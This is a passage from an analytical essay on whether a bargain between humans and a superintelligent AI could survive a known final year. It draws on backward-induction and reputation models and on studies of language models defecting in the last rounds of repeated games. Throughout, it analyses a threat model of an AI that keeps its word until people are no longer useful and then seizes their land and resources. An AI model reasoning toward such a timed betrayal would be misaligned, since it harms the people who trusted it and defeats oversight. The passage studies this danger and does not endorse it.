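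The two Claude models look more like the committed type. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. The 57% is hard to interpret because the larger models played against fixed programs, some of which defect in every round or at random, and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly copied its opponent's last move. It cooperated in 93% of cases after its opponent had cooperated and in under 5% after its opponent had defected. If about six in ten opponents cooperated in round 9, these two rates would be enough to produce 57% in round 10, without any reaction to the end of the game. So the figure probably understates how often the model would cooperate in round 10 with a partner who has always cooperated. The opponents' moves can't explain the zero for Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the programs always cooperate.

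Affonso, drawing on earlier experiments, puts human cooperation in the last round at 10 to 20%. If an AI kept its word that rarely, humans in the running example would be willing to supply in the last year only if L were at most 0.11 (at 10%) or 0.25 (at 20%). These averages include pairs whose cooperation had already broken down, so they understate how often people cooperate with a partner who has cooperated until then.

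These results are tentative for the larger models, which played only one trial against each program in each game. The 25 models performed similarly in games that reward strategic reasoning, but their overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference too large to be sampling error. Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does.

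GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as backward induction recommends, but a model can make the same choice without using induction. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models and printed some of the reasoning of one of them, Qwen3-8B. In the third round of a 30-round match, Qwen3-8B let p be the probability that its opponent would cooperate, calculated that cooperating was worth 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect because 4p + 1 is always larger. This reasoning is correct for a game played once, but it ignores the 27 rounds still to come and would lead to defection even if the game had no end.

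Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. Without the reminder, the model had cooperated with generous opponents 53 percentage points more often than with exploitative ones. With it, the gap grew to 80 points. The model could take the future into account, but had not been doing so before the reminder.

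Another experiment tested the effect of resilient cooperators, players who keep cooperating and do not retaliate. Five copies of a model played ten-round matches against one another, and in some groups two of the five were instructed to play this way. This made the other three copies more cooperative among models trained to reason at length before answering, but less cooperative among ordinary chat models. The models often did not show the human pattern of steady cooperation followed by lasting defection. Their defections were scattered through the match, so it is hard to say whether the point at which cooperation ends is moving earlier.

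*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests for a reaction to the last round of a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot, which pays each of them 0.4 for every token in it. Contributing a token therefore costs its owner 0.6 but brings the group 1.6, so a selfish player contributes nothing in the last round and, by induction, nothing in any earlier round. People usually begin by giving about half of their tokens and give less over the ten rounds.

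The models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from very small to medium-sized, kept their contributions level or raised them instead of following this pattern. They gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but they did not give less in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that such models recognise the general kind of game and behave in the way that goes with it, without working backward from the end. This may be true only of smaller and older models, since Gemini 3 Pro clearly treated the tenth round differently from the ninth.

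### Recognising a textbook game

A language model that defects in the last round may have worked out that it should. It may also have read in its training text that rational players do this, since backward induction in the prisoner's dilemma is a standard example in economics textbooks. In *Time Without Death*, Liu (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by having an unnamed frontier language model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Liu's measure of end-game defection was about 0.89 for the language model, about 0.16 for a simple program that learned by trial and error, and about zero for programs that just reciprocate.

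Liu then removed the game's name and gave the two moves neutral labels. The language model's end-game defection fell to 0.00 in all three repetitions. Liu takes this as a sign that the model had recognised a famous game and did not understand in general why the last round is different. If so, a model's behaviour in a labelled game is poor evidence of what it would do in a real exchange with the same structure.

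The evidence for this is thin, with one model and three repetitions, and it conflicts with Affonso's results. His prompts also used neutral letters and did not name the game, but the newer Gemini models still stopped cooperating in round 10, so removing the labels does not prevent end-game defection in every model. However, those models may have recognized the game from its payoffs. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are almost as well known as the game's name, and a model that has seen them in many examples may not need the word "defect". A better test would also change the payoffs and the story, and keep only the game's structure.

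A result of exactly zero also calls for caution because it can come from an error in the analysis. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own paper on seven models playing strategic games. The first version reported that two models stopped bluffing altogether in one game when the researchers reworded the instructions. But the reworded prompts had left part of the record out of the log, and the software recorded the missing data as a bluffing rate of zero. With the error fixed, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 59% of the relevant cases under every wording, while GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8% under the original wording and 65 to 67% under the others.

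Nothing indicates that Liu's result has a similar origin. But Liu reports that the same frontier model appeared to contribute nothing in a public goods game, and attributes this to a probable fault in how the software read its answers. The corrected bluffing rates also partly support Liu's broader point, since the wording changed one of the two models' behaviour by more than most of the differences between models.

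### What the players knew about the end

The same audit shows how easily researchers can misread cooperation when they lose track of what the players knew. In one of its games, pairs of models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma and could send each other messages. The prompt gave the number of the current round but not the total. The first version of the paper nonetheless compared the models' choices with what backward induction predicts for a game of known length, so it counted every cooperative move as a departure from rational play.

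But the induction works only if the players know which round is the last, and the models did not. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison and now report the cooperation as a finding about behaviour only. The models cooperated in about 94% of cases in the first two rounds and in about 89% from round 11 to the end. A drop in the last round would have been surprising, since the models did not know it was the last.

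In the first version, cooperation also appeared to fall to 76%, which looked like the beginning of unraveling. Most of this decline came from one model, Kimi K2 Thinking. On 78% of its moves, it used up its text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection by default. Most of the apparent decline was therefore not evidence that language models unravel like people.

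### From test prompts to a real last year

A superintelligence would not need a prompt's wording to know that the end had come. If some current models keep cooperating only because they fail to notice that a game is about to end, more capable systems will probably notice and stop cooperating. For the same reason, a model that cooperates to the end of a game without labels gives little reassurance that a superintelligence would do the same, even if the result holds up.

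The models' defections are also hard to generalize to a superintelligence. As far as anyone knows, the models gain nothing from the points in these games. A model that takes 5 points instead of 3 in the tenth round may be giving what it thinks is the right answer to an exercise, and a model that passes them up has lost nothing it wanted. Experimenters can at least pay human players money. Nobody has yet tested a language model in a repeated exchange where it demonstrably cares about the proceeds, knows which round is last and can keep everything by cheating in that round.

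Experiments that pair people with a model come a little closer to the bargain. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played games with GPT-5.2 that ended at random, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Jiang, Wang and Hui, in which people and language models broadly cooperated in games of fixed length. In both studies the model had little to gain, and the people could stop cooperating whenever they liked.

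Affonso's comparison is the most useful for a bargain with a superintelligence, because it suggests that skill at strategy doesn't determine what a system does in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could both follow the rules and both answered cooperation with cooperation, but they acted differently in round 10. Something in their training caused the difference. This weakens the claim that any sufficiently intelligent player must cheat at the end, and it means a capable AI of the committed type is possible, at least in principle.

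It also means that training can remove the disposition. Affonso compared successive models from the same developers. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. The models' general abilities would not have predicted either change. Humans who bargain with an AI over decades would deal with many successive models, and the one running in year T would matter most.

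## When the AI has little to gain from breaking the bargain at the end

Backward induction starts from a betrayal in the last year, which requires only that the AI gain something by cheating then. In the running example it gains B − 1, or 1. But a superintelligence that has no more use for people may also have little reason to harm them, so the gain could be tiny or zero.

### A last year that could go either way

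The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that a known last day need not destroy cooperation. Their result applies when the game played in each round has, for each player, at least two equilibria worth different amounts to that player. Under some weak further conditions, a long enough game then has subgame-perfect equilibria with almost any achievable average payoff that gives each player at least what they could secure against hostile opponents. The joint project in year 5, described earlier, worked for the same reason.

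In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoît and Krishna require only that the players face a severe enough threat in the closing rounds. The threat need not grow with the length of the game. Even in a 1,000-year bargain, it only has to deter cheating in the last few years, because the prospect of losing the benefits of those years then deters cheating earlier. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, Smith (1995) showed that it can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at the outset, if that player's actions can then reward or punish a second player, and so on.

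Suppose the running example lasts five years and B is 2 in the first four but only 1 in the fifth. In year 5 the AI gets 1 whether it keeps its word or not, as long as humans supply. If humans expect it to keep its word, they supply, and it has no reason to cheat. If they expect it to cheat, they withhold, and it gets nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, so humans can promise to supply in year 5 if the AI has kept its word until then and to withhold if it hasn't. In year 4 the AI then gets 1 + 1 by keeping its word and 2 + 0 by breaking it, so it gains nothing by cheating. In year 3 it gets 3 by keeping its word and 2 by breaking it, and the advantage of keeping its word is larger still in years 1 and 2, so cooperation can last all five years.

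One such year may not be enough. If B were 3 in the first four years, the AI would get 3 by cheating in year 4 and only 2 by waiting, so humans would withhold that year, and the earlier years would unravel as before. If the AI were indifferent in each of the last three years, cheating just before them would gain it 2 but lose it 3, so the bargain could hold.

An AI that is indifferent between keeping and breaking the bargain may cooperate, but it has no reason to prefer cooperating. It could just as well decide by coin toss in year 5, and with L = 9 humans would not supply at those odds.

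The result also requires the AI to gain exactly as much from keeping its word in year 5 as from cheating. If it gains anything by cheating that year, the usual induction applies. If it loses even a hundredth of a unit by cheating, it will keep its word, and humans will supply it regardless of what it did earlier. Humans then can't credibly threaten to withhold in year 5, so the AI has nothing to lose by cheating in year 4, and the induction starts there instead.

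Benoît and Krishna also show that if each player has even a small chance of being indifferent among all outcomes in the closing rounds, a long enough game again allows almost any average payoff. They compare this indifference to "senility" because it appears only late in the game.

### Gains too small to matter

A player might also pass up a gain that is small but not zero. The economist Roy Radner studied this possibility in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980) for firms that agree to limit output and keep prices high. Each firm can gain by producing more than it promised, and if the industry has a known last day, backward induction implies that the cartel never forms. Radner assumed instead that firms are satisfied to get close to their best possible result. He found that a cartel can then last for any given time, provided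 that the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms. Economists call this an epsilon-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by deviating.

Suppose the AI gets 1 for each year it cooperates and B = 2 for a year in which it cheats, and the bargain lasts T = 100 years. If it always keeps its word, it gets 100. If it cheats in the last year, it gets 101, a gain of 1 percent, or 0.01 per year. If it ignores gains of that size, a hundred years of cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium. In a five-year bargain, cheating in the last year would gain it 20 percent, which is harder to ignore.

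The AI can gain just 1 percent by breaking the bargain while people lose an enormous amount. If it covers farmland with solar panels in year 100, it may add very little to its power supply, but the people who lived on that land lose their food. With L = 1,000, they end the century with 99 − 1,000 = −901, while the AI gets 101. They would need to be 99.9% sure that the AI will pass up the extra unit before supplying in the last year.

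In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) point out that the gain from breaking the bargain at the end looks small only from the start of the game. An AI that values each year's payoff 5 percent less than the one before would value a gain of 1 in year 100 at about 0.006 in year 1. But when year 100 comes, it has already collected its first 99 units and is choosing between 1 and 2. Their stricter definition of equilibrium therefore requires each player's choice to be within epsilon of the best available, measured at the time of the choice. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cheating a cooperative partner also brings an extra 1, the only such equilibrium for any epsilon below 1 is to defect in every round, however long the game.

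Radner also considered a version in which players average a gain over the years that remain. If the AI ignores average gains of up to 0.05 per year, it would still keep its word in year 81, when the gain from cheating averages exactly 0.05 over the last twenty years, counting that one. Humans could therefore supply through year 81 and then stop. They would give up 19 years of trade to avoid the period in which the AI's average gain from cheating would exceed 0.05.

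Humans can save most of those years if they can vary the size of the exchange. Benoît and Krishna describe a result by Chou and Geanakoplos for games in which players can choose any amount, and where they ignore total gains below some threshold, however small. In the running example, suppose that an exchange of half the size halves every payoff, and that the AI ignores gains of up to 0.01 even at the moment of choice. Humans can supply fully through year 92 and then wind the exchange down:

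| Year | Size of the exchange | AI's gain from cheating that year | AI's later payoffs if it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 93 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 94 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 95 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 96 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the AI cheated in any year but the last, it would lose at least as much as it gained. In the last year, year 100, it gives up a gain of only 0.01 by not cheating. Each side ends with 93.28 out of a possible 100. If the AI cheats at the end, humans lose 0.01 × L instead of L.

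This answers the objection of Mailath and colleagues, because the gain that the AI must ignore is small even on the last day. But it works only if the AI can take no more than humans hand over that year. If the AI can seize their land and power stations however little they supply, winding down the exchange doesn't reduce what they can lose. The AI must also ignore some gain, however small. Otherwise the exchange in year 100 has to be zero, and so does every exchange before it.

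People ignore small gains partly because finding and collecting them takes effort. A superintelligence could do both with very little effort, so if it left a small gain alone, the reason would more likely be something in its goals.

### Less power to obstruct, less reason to harm

Barnett (2024) argues in the discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as AIs come to need people less, they will also have less motive to harm them. As human labor becomes less relevant to the economy, people will be less able to strike back, so harming them will be easier. But they will also be less able to get in the AIs' way, so AIs will gain less by harming them. Barnett compares people in this position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone's plans in a modern economy. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would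 have a reason to oppose them.

Barnett argues that B, the AI's gain from cheating, falls as humans lose influence. Suppose the AI would gain 0.8 from removing people who obstruct its plans and 0.4 from using their land and energy. Overpowering them uses up 0.2, leaving a net gain of 1. Once people have no influence, they obstruct nothing and take no effort to overpower, so the gain falls to the 0.4 from land and energy. Barnett is right that the gain shrinks, but the induction works for any gain above zero.

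Critics therefore concentrate on the resources. The AI can't use the land, energy and materials that people are using. *But why would the AI kill us*, which considers what an AI that cared nothing for people would do, notes how much energy the living world contains. Another page of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, compares people to chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of space and little against chimpanzees, but they destroy chimpanzee habitat anyway, because they can keep the land they have and take more. An AI could likewise use the resources of both space and Earth. Leaving people alone would mean giving up some of those resources, though relatively few.

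Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences that don't care about people would take even that. An AI that ignored gains that small would leave it alone. People can therefore agree on the size of the gain and still disagree about whether an AI would pass it up.

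Barnett anticipates the comparison with animals and gives three reasons why people would fare better. First, people can negotiate, trade and form agreements, so an AI could include them in its institutions more easily than it could include wild animals. That makes leaving people alone less of a burden, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to accept the remaining burden once they have nothing to offer. Second, AIs may develop a norm against harming weaker agents, because each may one day be weaker than its successors, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. This would give an AI a reason to keep the peace, but only if it expects to be overtaken and thinks the norm will then protect it. A single superintelligence that controls its own successors might not expect either. Third, people might enhance their own abilities, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers.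 If that kept them useful, it would postpone T but not change the AI's choice when T came.

Barnett also thinks that AI will create so much wealth that even a poor deal could leave people a comfortable retirement. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people cheap to support, but argues that it gives an AI no reason to support them if it doesn't care about them. One of Barnett's critics in the same discussion expects the deal to get steadily worse for humans, because as war becomes less risky for the AIs and humans have less to offer, the AIs can demand more in return for peace, until they take everything.

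A small gain helps humans because it is easy to outweigh. In Mohseni's model of competing AI systems, those that leave people nothing spread at the expense of the others only if the expected penalty is smaller than the share the others leave. If people need a billionth of all resources, monitors who catch one offender in a thousand and confiscate a hundredth of what it has would impose an expected penalty ten thousand times that share. This still requires somebody who is able and willing to punish a superintelligence after T.

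### Limited and open-ended goals

Writers on AI risk often call an AI indifferent if it doesn't care what happens to people. In game theory, a player is indifferent between two choices if it values them equally. An AI can be indifferent to people and still strictly prefer taking their fields to leaving them alone. The tie that Benoît and Krishna analyse requires indifference in the game-theoretic sense, which would arise if nothing people had was of any use to the AI and taking it had no downside for the AI. Humans and the AI could then cooperate until T, though the bargain would also unravel if both sides expected it to.

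An AI with a limited appetite wants a certain amount and has no use for more. Suppose it wants 50 units in total, doesn't mind waiting for them, and can trade with humans for 100 years. If it trades honestly for one unit a year, it will have 49 by the start of year 50. Cheating that year would bring it two units, but it can use only one, so it gains nothing by cheating and the induction has no betrayal to start from. If it wants 200 units, it will have 99 by the start of year 100 and can use both units from cheating. It therefore cheats in that last year, T, and the induction starts there, as it would if the AI's appetite had no limit.

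The limit protects people if the AI reaches it while they are still useful. It may also protect them if the AI is in no hurry and is confident it can reach the limit later without their land. Barnett's argument is strongest here, because such an AI would have little reason to harm people except to stop them from interfering, and people would be less and less able to interfere.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* predicts that even a fully satisfied AI would probably leave humans badly off. Mohseni grants that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people who want only to consume. But he argues that if people also want to be able to correct the AI, it must care about them to some degree, since it gains nothing by accepting correction.

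An AI with open-ended goals always has some use for more land or energy. However rich it already is, it gains by breaking the bargain in year T unless taking the resources would hurt its goals more than having them would help. If it does gain, the induction starts at T. Mohseni cites earlier arguments that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but he treats the idea that a superintelligence would have such goals as an assumption that could be false.

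Goals that look limited may not be. An AI that wants to make exactly 50 machines might also want to be as sure as possible of its count, and it could always use more computing power to check again. In year T it would have the same reason to take people's land as an AI that wanted as many machines as possible.

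## Uncertainty about the AI's type: the reputation models

An AI with open-ended goals will probably gain something by breaking the bargain in year T, but the bargain unravels only if humans are also certain that the AI will break it. In three papers from 1982, the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt can prevent this kind of unraveling. If humans think there is even a small chance that the AI is a committed type, which keeps its word even when it would gain by breaking it, an ordinary AI has a reason to behave like one, and a long bargain can last until its final years. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of doubt among the most common ways to restore cooperation in games with a known end. The doubt leaves the logic of the induction intact but removes its assumption that humans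 know which type of AI they face.

### Three models of a small doubt

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, returned to Selten's chain store. In their version, a competitor gets 0 by staying out, *b* by entering a town where the store shares the market, and *b* − 1 by entering one where the store fights, with *b* between 0 and 1. The store gets *a* (more than 1) if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights. Competitors think there is a small chance the store is "strong", meaning it would rather fight than share.

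A weak store that shares even one market reveals that it is weak, and every later competitor enters. If it fights, competitors remain unsure whether it is weak. Suppose b is one half and competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong. Kreps and Wilson show that nobody enters while more than ten towns remain, because even a weak store would be sure to fight. As the number of towns grows, a weak store's average profit per town approaches a, the full monopoly profit, whereas it would be 0 if competitors knew the store was weak.

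Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium because subgame perfection is too weak when players are unsure whom they face. In a sequential equilibrium, each player must do the best they can at every point, given their beliefs, and update those beliefs on new evidence by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. To single out their equilibrium, Kreps and Wilson also assume that seeing the store fight never makes competitors think it less likely to be strong.

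*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) models the doubt differently. The store always loses money by fighting, and competitors are fairly sure of this, but they think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting and a small chance that it follows one of always sharing. The result is much the same, and Milgrom and Roberts show that it is the only equilibrium in which every player acts rationally at each stage. Even as both small probabilities approach zero, the chance that a price war deters the next competitor does not. A reputation is worth more when the store has more markets left to defend and when it cares more about future profits.

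The third paper, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), deals with cooperation directly. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets a > 1 and the other player gets b < 0. The second player thinks there is a small probability that the first can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

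If the first player ever departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that he is rational, the usual induction applies, and they defect for the rest of the game. Departing therefore earns him at most a, and only once. Now suppose that n rounds remain and the second player gives tit-for-tat a probability of q. She can cooperate until he first defects and defect from then on, which earns her at least qn + b on average. A player who copies his partner never ends up far behind her, so his payoff from sticking to tit-for-tat also grows with n and exceeds a when n is large enough.

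Kreps and colleagues show that this is so whenever more than (2a − 4b + 2q) / q rounds remain. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many experiments use, a is 2 and b is −0.5 on this scale. The first player is then sure to play tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain if q is 10%, or more than 602 if q is 1%. They say that these limits are loose and that cooperation should last much longer. The limits do not depend on the length of the game, so the same limit on the number of rounds with defection applies to a game of 10,000 rounds as to a much shorter one.

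### The last two years of the bargain

Kreps and Wilson's method for the chain-store game also solves the running example. Let the belief be the probability that humans assign to the committed type at the start of a year, with the rest assigned to the ordinary type.

In the last year, an ordinary AI breaks the bargain, so humans supply only if they think the probability that the AI is not ordinary is at least p*, which is one half when L = 1.

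Suppose that two years remain and the belief is 60%. If the ordinary AI keeps its word, humans learn nothing, because the committed type would have done the same. Their belief stays at 60% and they supply again. The AI gets 1 this year and 2 next year if it waits until next year to break the bargain, but only 2 in total if it breaks it now, so it keeps its word this year for certain.

If humans think there is a 40% chance that the AI is committed, they can't be certain whether an ordinary AI would keep its word. If they were sure it would, a kept promise would leave their belief at 40%, and they would withhold in the last year. The ordinary AI would then do better to break its word and take 2 now than to keep it and get 1. If they were sure it would break its word, a kept promise would prove that the AI was committed, and they would supply in the last year. An ordinary AI would then do better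 to keep its word and collect 3.

In equilibrium the ordinary AI therefore sometimes keeps its word and sometimes breaks it, in proportions that bring humans' belief that the AI is committed to one half after a kept promise. Here it keeps its word with probability 2/3. Out of 100 cases, all 40 committed AIs and 40 of the 60 ordinary ones keep their word, so half the AIs that do so are committed. Humans see a kept promise with probability 0.8, which is their prior belief of 0.4 divided by p*.

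They are willing to supply if that figure is at least p*. With two years left, the belief must therefore be at least p* squared, or 25%. At exactly 25%, an ordinary AI keeps its word one time in three.

After a kept promise, humans enter the last year with a belief of one half, which makes supplying and withholding equally good for them. The AI is willing to randomize between keeping its promise and cheating only if humans then supply with probability one half, because that makes waiting worth 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as cheating at once. Rosenthal's calculation has the same break-even probability, but there it was an estimate the AI had to start with, while here it follows from the humans' doubt about the AI's type.

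Repeating the argument for earlier years shows that, with k years left including the present one, humans supply if their belief is at least p* to the power k. An ordinary AI is certain to keep its word if the belief is at least t, where t is p* to the power k − 1. If the belief x is below t, the AI keeps its word with probability x(1 − t) / ((1 − x)t), so that a kept promise raises the belief to exactly t. Kreps and Wilson's formula for the weak store is the same, with b in place of p*.

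Suppose that L = 1, B = 2, and humans start with p0 = 1%. The ordinary AI keeps its word for certain while eight or more years remain. After that, as long as humans keep supplying and it keeps its word, the bargain runs as follows:

| Years left | Humans' belief in the committed type | Chance that humans supply | Chance that an ordinary AI keeps its word if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% |
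| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 49% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Once humans withhold in one of these years, they withhold for good, because they learn nothing new about the AI and the belief they need in order to supply it rises every year. The chain store can repair its reputation by fighting the next competitor who enters, but the AI cannot show good faith to people who have stopped supplying it. This also hurts a committed AI, which is perfectly honest. If humans follow the table, the chance that they supply it in all of the last seven years is one in 64.

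A reputation model can avoid the seemingly odd assumption that a superintelligence would decide at random whether to keep its word. Milgrom and Roberts suppose that stores differ slightly in how much a price war costs them, and that only the store knows its own cost. Each store then has one best choice, and competitors face a probability only because they cannot tell which store they are dealing with. Similarly, an AI might know exactly what it would gain by cheating and never randomise, while people who don't know the figure see only a chance that it will cheat.

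### How long the endgame lasts

The endgame is the final stretch in which an ordinary AI may break the bargain. It begins in the first year in which the humans' belief is below p* to the power k − 1. Because the belief stays at p0 until then, only p0 and L affect the length of the endgame:

| | p0 = 1% | p0 = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 7 years | 10 years |
| L = 9 | 44 years | 66 years |
| L = 99 | 459 years | 688 years |

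With L = 1, making humans ten times more doubtful lengthens the endgame by only three years. Raising L has a much larger effect. For large L, the endgame's length is close to L times the natural logarithm of 1/p0, so doubling L, the amount humans stand to lose, roughly doubles the endgame.

T determines only whether the bargain starts. In a five-year bargain with L = 1, humans need a p0 of at least 1/32, or about 3%, to supply at all. With L = 99 and p0 = 1%, they supply only if the bargain has at least 459 years to run. Otherwise they never supply, just as if they were sure that the AI was ordinary. With 500 years to run, they can count on 41 good years.

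If the AI would either always keep its word or cheat in the first year, humans would need a p0 of 17% for the same bargain, as calculated earlier. An ordinary AI that plans ahead is therefore a safer partner at the start than one that cheats right away. For L = 9 and T = 5, the gap is much smaller because the endgame takes up the whole bargain. Humans would need a p0 of 59% with the AI that plans ahead and 64% with the one that cheats right away.

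The AI's gain from cheating, B, doesn't change the length of the endgame, but it affects how long the bargain lasts once the endgame starts. For the ordinary AI to be willing to wait, humans must supply with probability (B − 1) / B in each year after the first. When B is 2, humans stop about half the time in each year, so the bargain usually ends within two or three years of the start of the endgame. With L = 99, centuries of possible trade are lost. When B is 100, humans supply 99% of the time, and the bargain typically lasts decades longer. One of the model's least believable predictions is that people should trust an AI more when it has more to gain by cheating.

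B matters more obviously if the AI discounts the future. Waiting a year to cheat is worthwhile only if next year's payoffs are worth at least (B − 1) / B as much to the AI as this year's. That fraction is 50% when B = 2 and 99% when B = 100. An AI that could seize almost everything and discounted the future by 5% a year would cheat the first time humans supplied it. Humans would then supply it only if p0 were already at least p*. Kreps and Wilson find the same for an impatient chain store, which gives in to the first competitor that enters.

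If the AI is patient, a small doubt about its type can produce large gains for both sides. With L = 1, p0 = 1% and T = 40, humans can expect a total of about 33 and an ordinary AI 35, out of a possible 40 each. Both would get nothing if humans were certain that the AI was ordinary.

### It has to be the right kind of doubt

Humans might also suspect that the AI is worse than ordinary and would break the bargain every year regardless of the consequences. If this were their only doubt, one kept promise would show that the AI was ordinary. Humans would then expect it to cheat in the last year, and the bargain would unravel as before. A 1% chance that the AI is this worse type therefore doesn't help sustain the bargain, whereas a 1% chance that it is honest can sustain a long one.

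Kreps and Wilson suspected that their result was one case of a more general one, in which an analyst could get "whatever one wishes" from a long enough game by choosing the right small doubt. Game theory provides no rule for choosing that doubt. The models therefore show that a bargain with a superintelligence can last if humans have one particular doubt and the AI knows it, but they do not predict that it will last. They also treat the question of whether humans would be right to believe in a committed type as settled before play begins.

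In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also requires each player to have doubts about the other's payoffs. Kreps and colleagues suppose that each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, though so is defection throughout. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, nobody ever cooperates. The player whose payoffs are known is sure to defect in the last round. Someone who prefers mutual cooperation still doesn't want to be cheated, so they defect too, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

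The bargain avoids this problem because humans cannot cheat. They gain nothing by withholding from an honest AI, so it is enough that they are unsure whether the AI is honest. If humans could also cheat, for example by breaking a promise not to switch the AI off, the AI would need some reason to believe they might be honest in the last year.

The bargain can also last when humans know that the AI is ordinary, if the AI is not sure that they know. It may then keep its word in case they still have doubts, and they can go on supplying as if they did. Kreps and colleagues show that the pretence can continue at any number of removes (the AI knows that they know, but they are not sure that it knows this, and so on), as long as the AI's type never becomes common knowledge. This could help people who have caught their AI planning to cheat, provided that they could keep the discovery secret from it.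 That would be hard if the AI were a superintelligence that handled most of their communications.

### The lending game

The first laboratory test used a game with nearly the same structure as the bargain. In Camerer and Weigelt's *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), one player decided whether to lend money and another decided whether to repay it or renege. Borrowers usually earned most by reneging, less by repaying and least if they got no loan. Lenders did best when the borrower repaid and worst when the borrower reneged. Each borrower met eight lenders in turn, and every lender could see the borrower's earlier choices.

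The experimenters also gave borrowers, with a small probability, payoffs that made repaying the best choice, and told everyone the probability. These borrowers stood in for the committed type. The theory predicts that the other borrowers will repay in the early periods and renege more and more often later. Lenders need the same rising beliefs as humans do in the bargain. Here p* is the chance of repayment at which a lender is just willing to lend.

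After many repetitions of the eight periods, people played roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers paid back more often, and went on doing so later in the game, than it predicts. Camerer and Weigelt found that the theory fits this behaviour if lenders believed there was a 17% chance, on top of the one they had been told about, that a borrower would prefer to pay back. They call this a "homemade" prior because lenders would have brought it into the laboratory themselves. On its own, a prior of 17% would confine the endgame in the running example to the last three years if L = 1, or to the last 17 if L = 9.

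People had good reason to bring such a prior, since some borrowers probably did dislike cheating a stranger. But Camerer and Weigelt worked out the 17% from the behaviour it was meant to explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Other economists later repeated the lending game and got similar results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people's behaviour changed, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this. The result counts against the part of the model that looked least believable above, in which the gain from cheating changes how often the trusting side trusts.

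Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted several modified versions of the theory to data from earlier experiments. Some versions fit well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied unpredictably between experimental designs. A homemade prior is therefore not a fixed fact about people that can be carried over to a new setting, let alone to a bargain with an AI.

*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2019) deals with the circularity by measuring the share of honest people separately, in games that people played only once. It then uses 28 sessions of eight-period games to test a different account of how reputations form. In this account, lenders learn from their own and others' experience. Some borrowers are honest and always repay, while the rest understand how lenders learn and "teach" them to trust. This account fits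 the data slightly better than a version of the equilibrium theory that allows for mistakes.

The theory predicts average behavior better than individual behavior. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including Andreoni and Miller's, overall cooperation rises and falls roughly as Kreps and colleagues would expect. But when other economists examined players individually in a similar experiment, only 25% behaved consistently with the theory.

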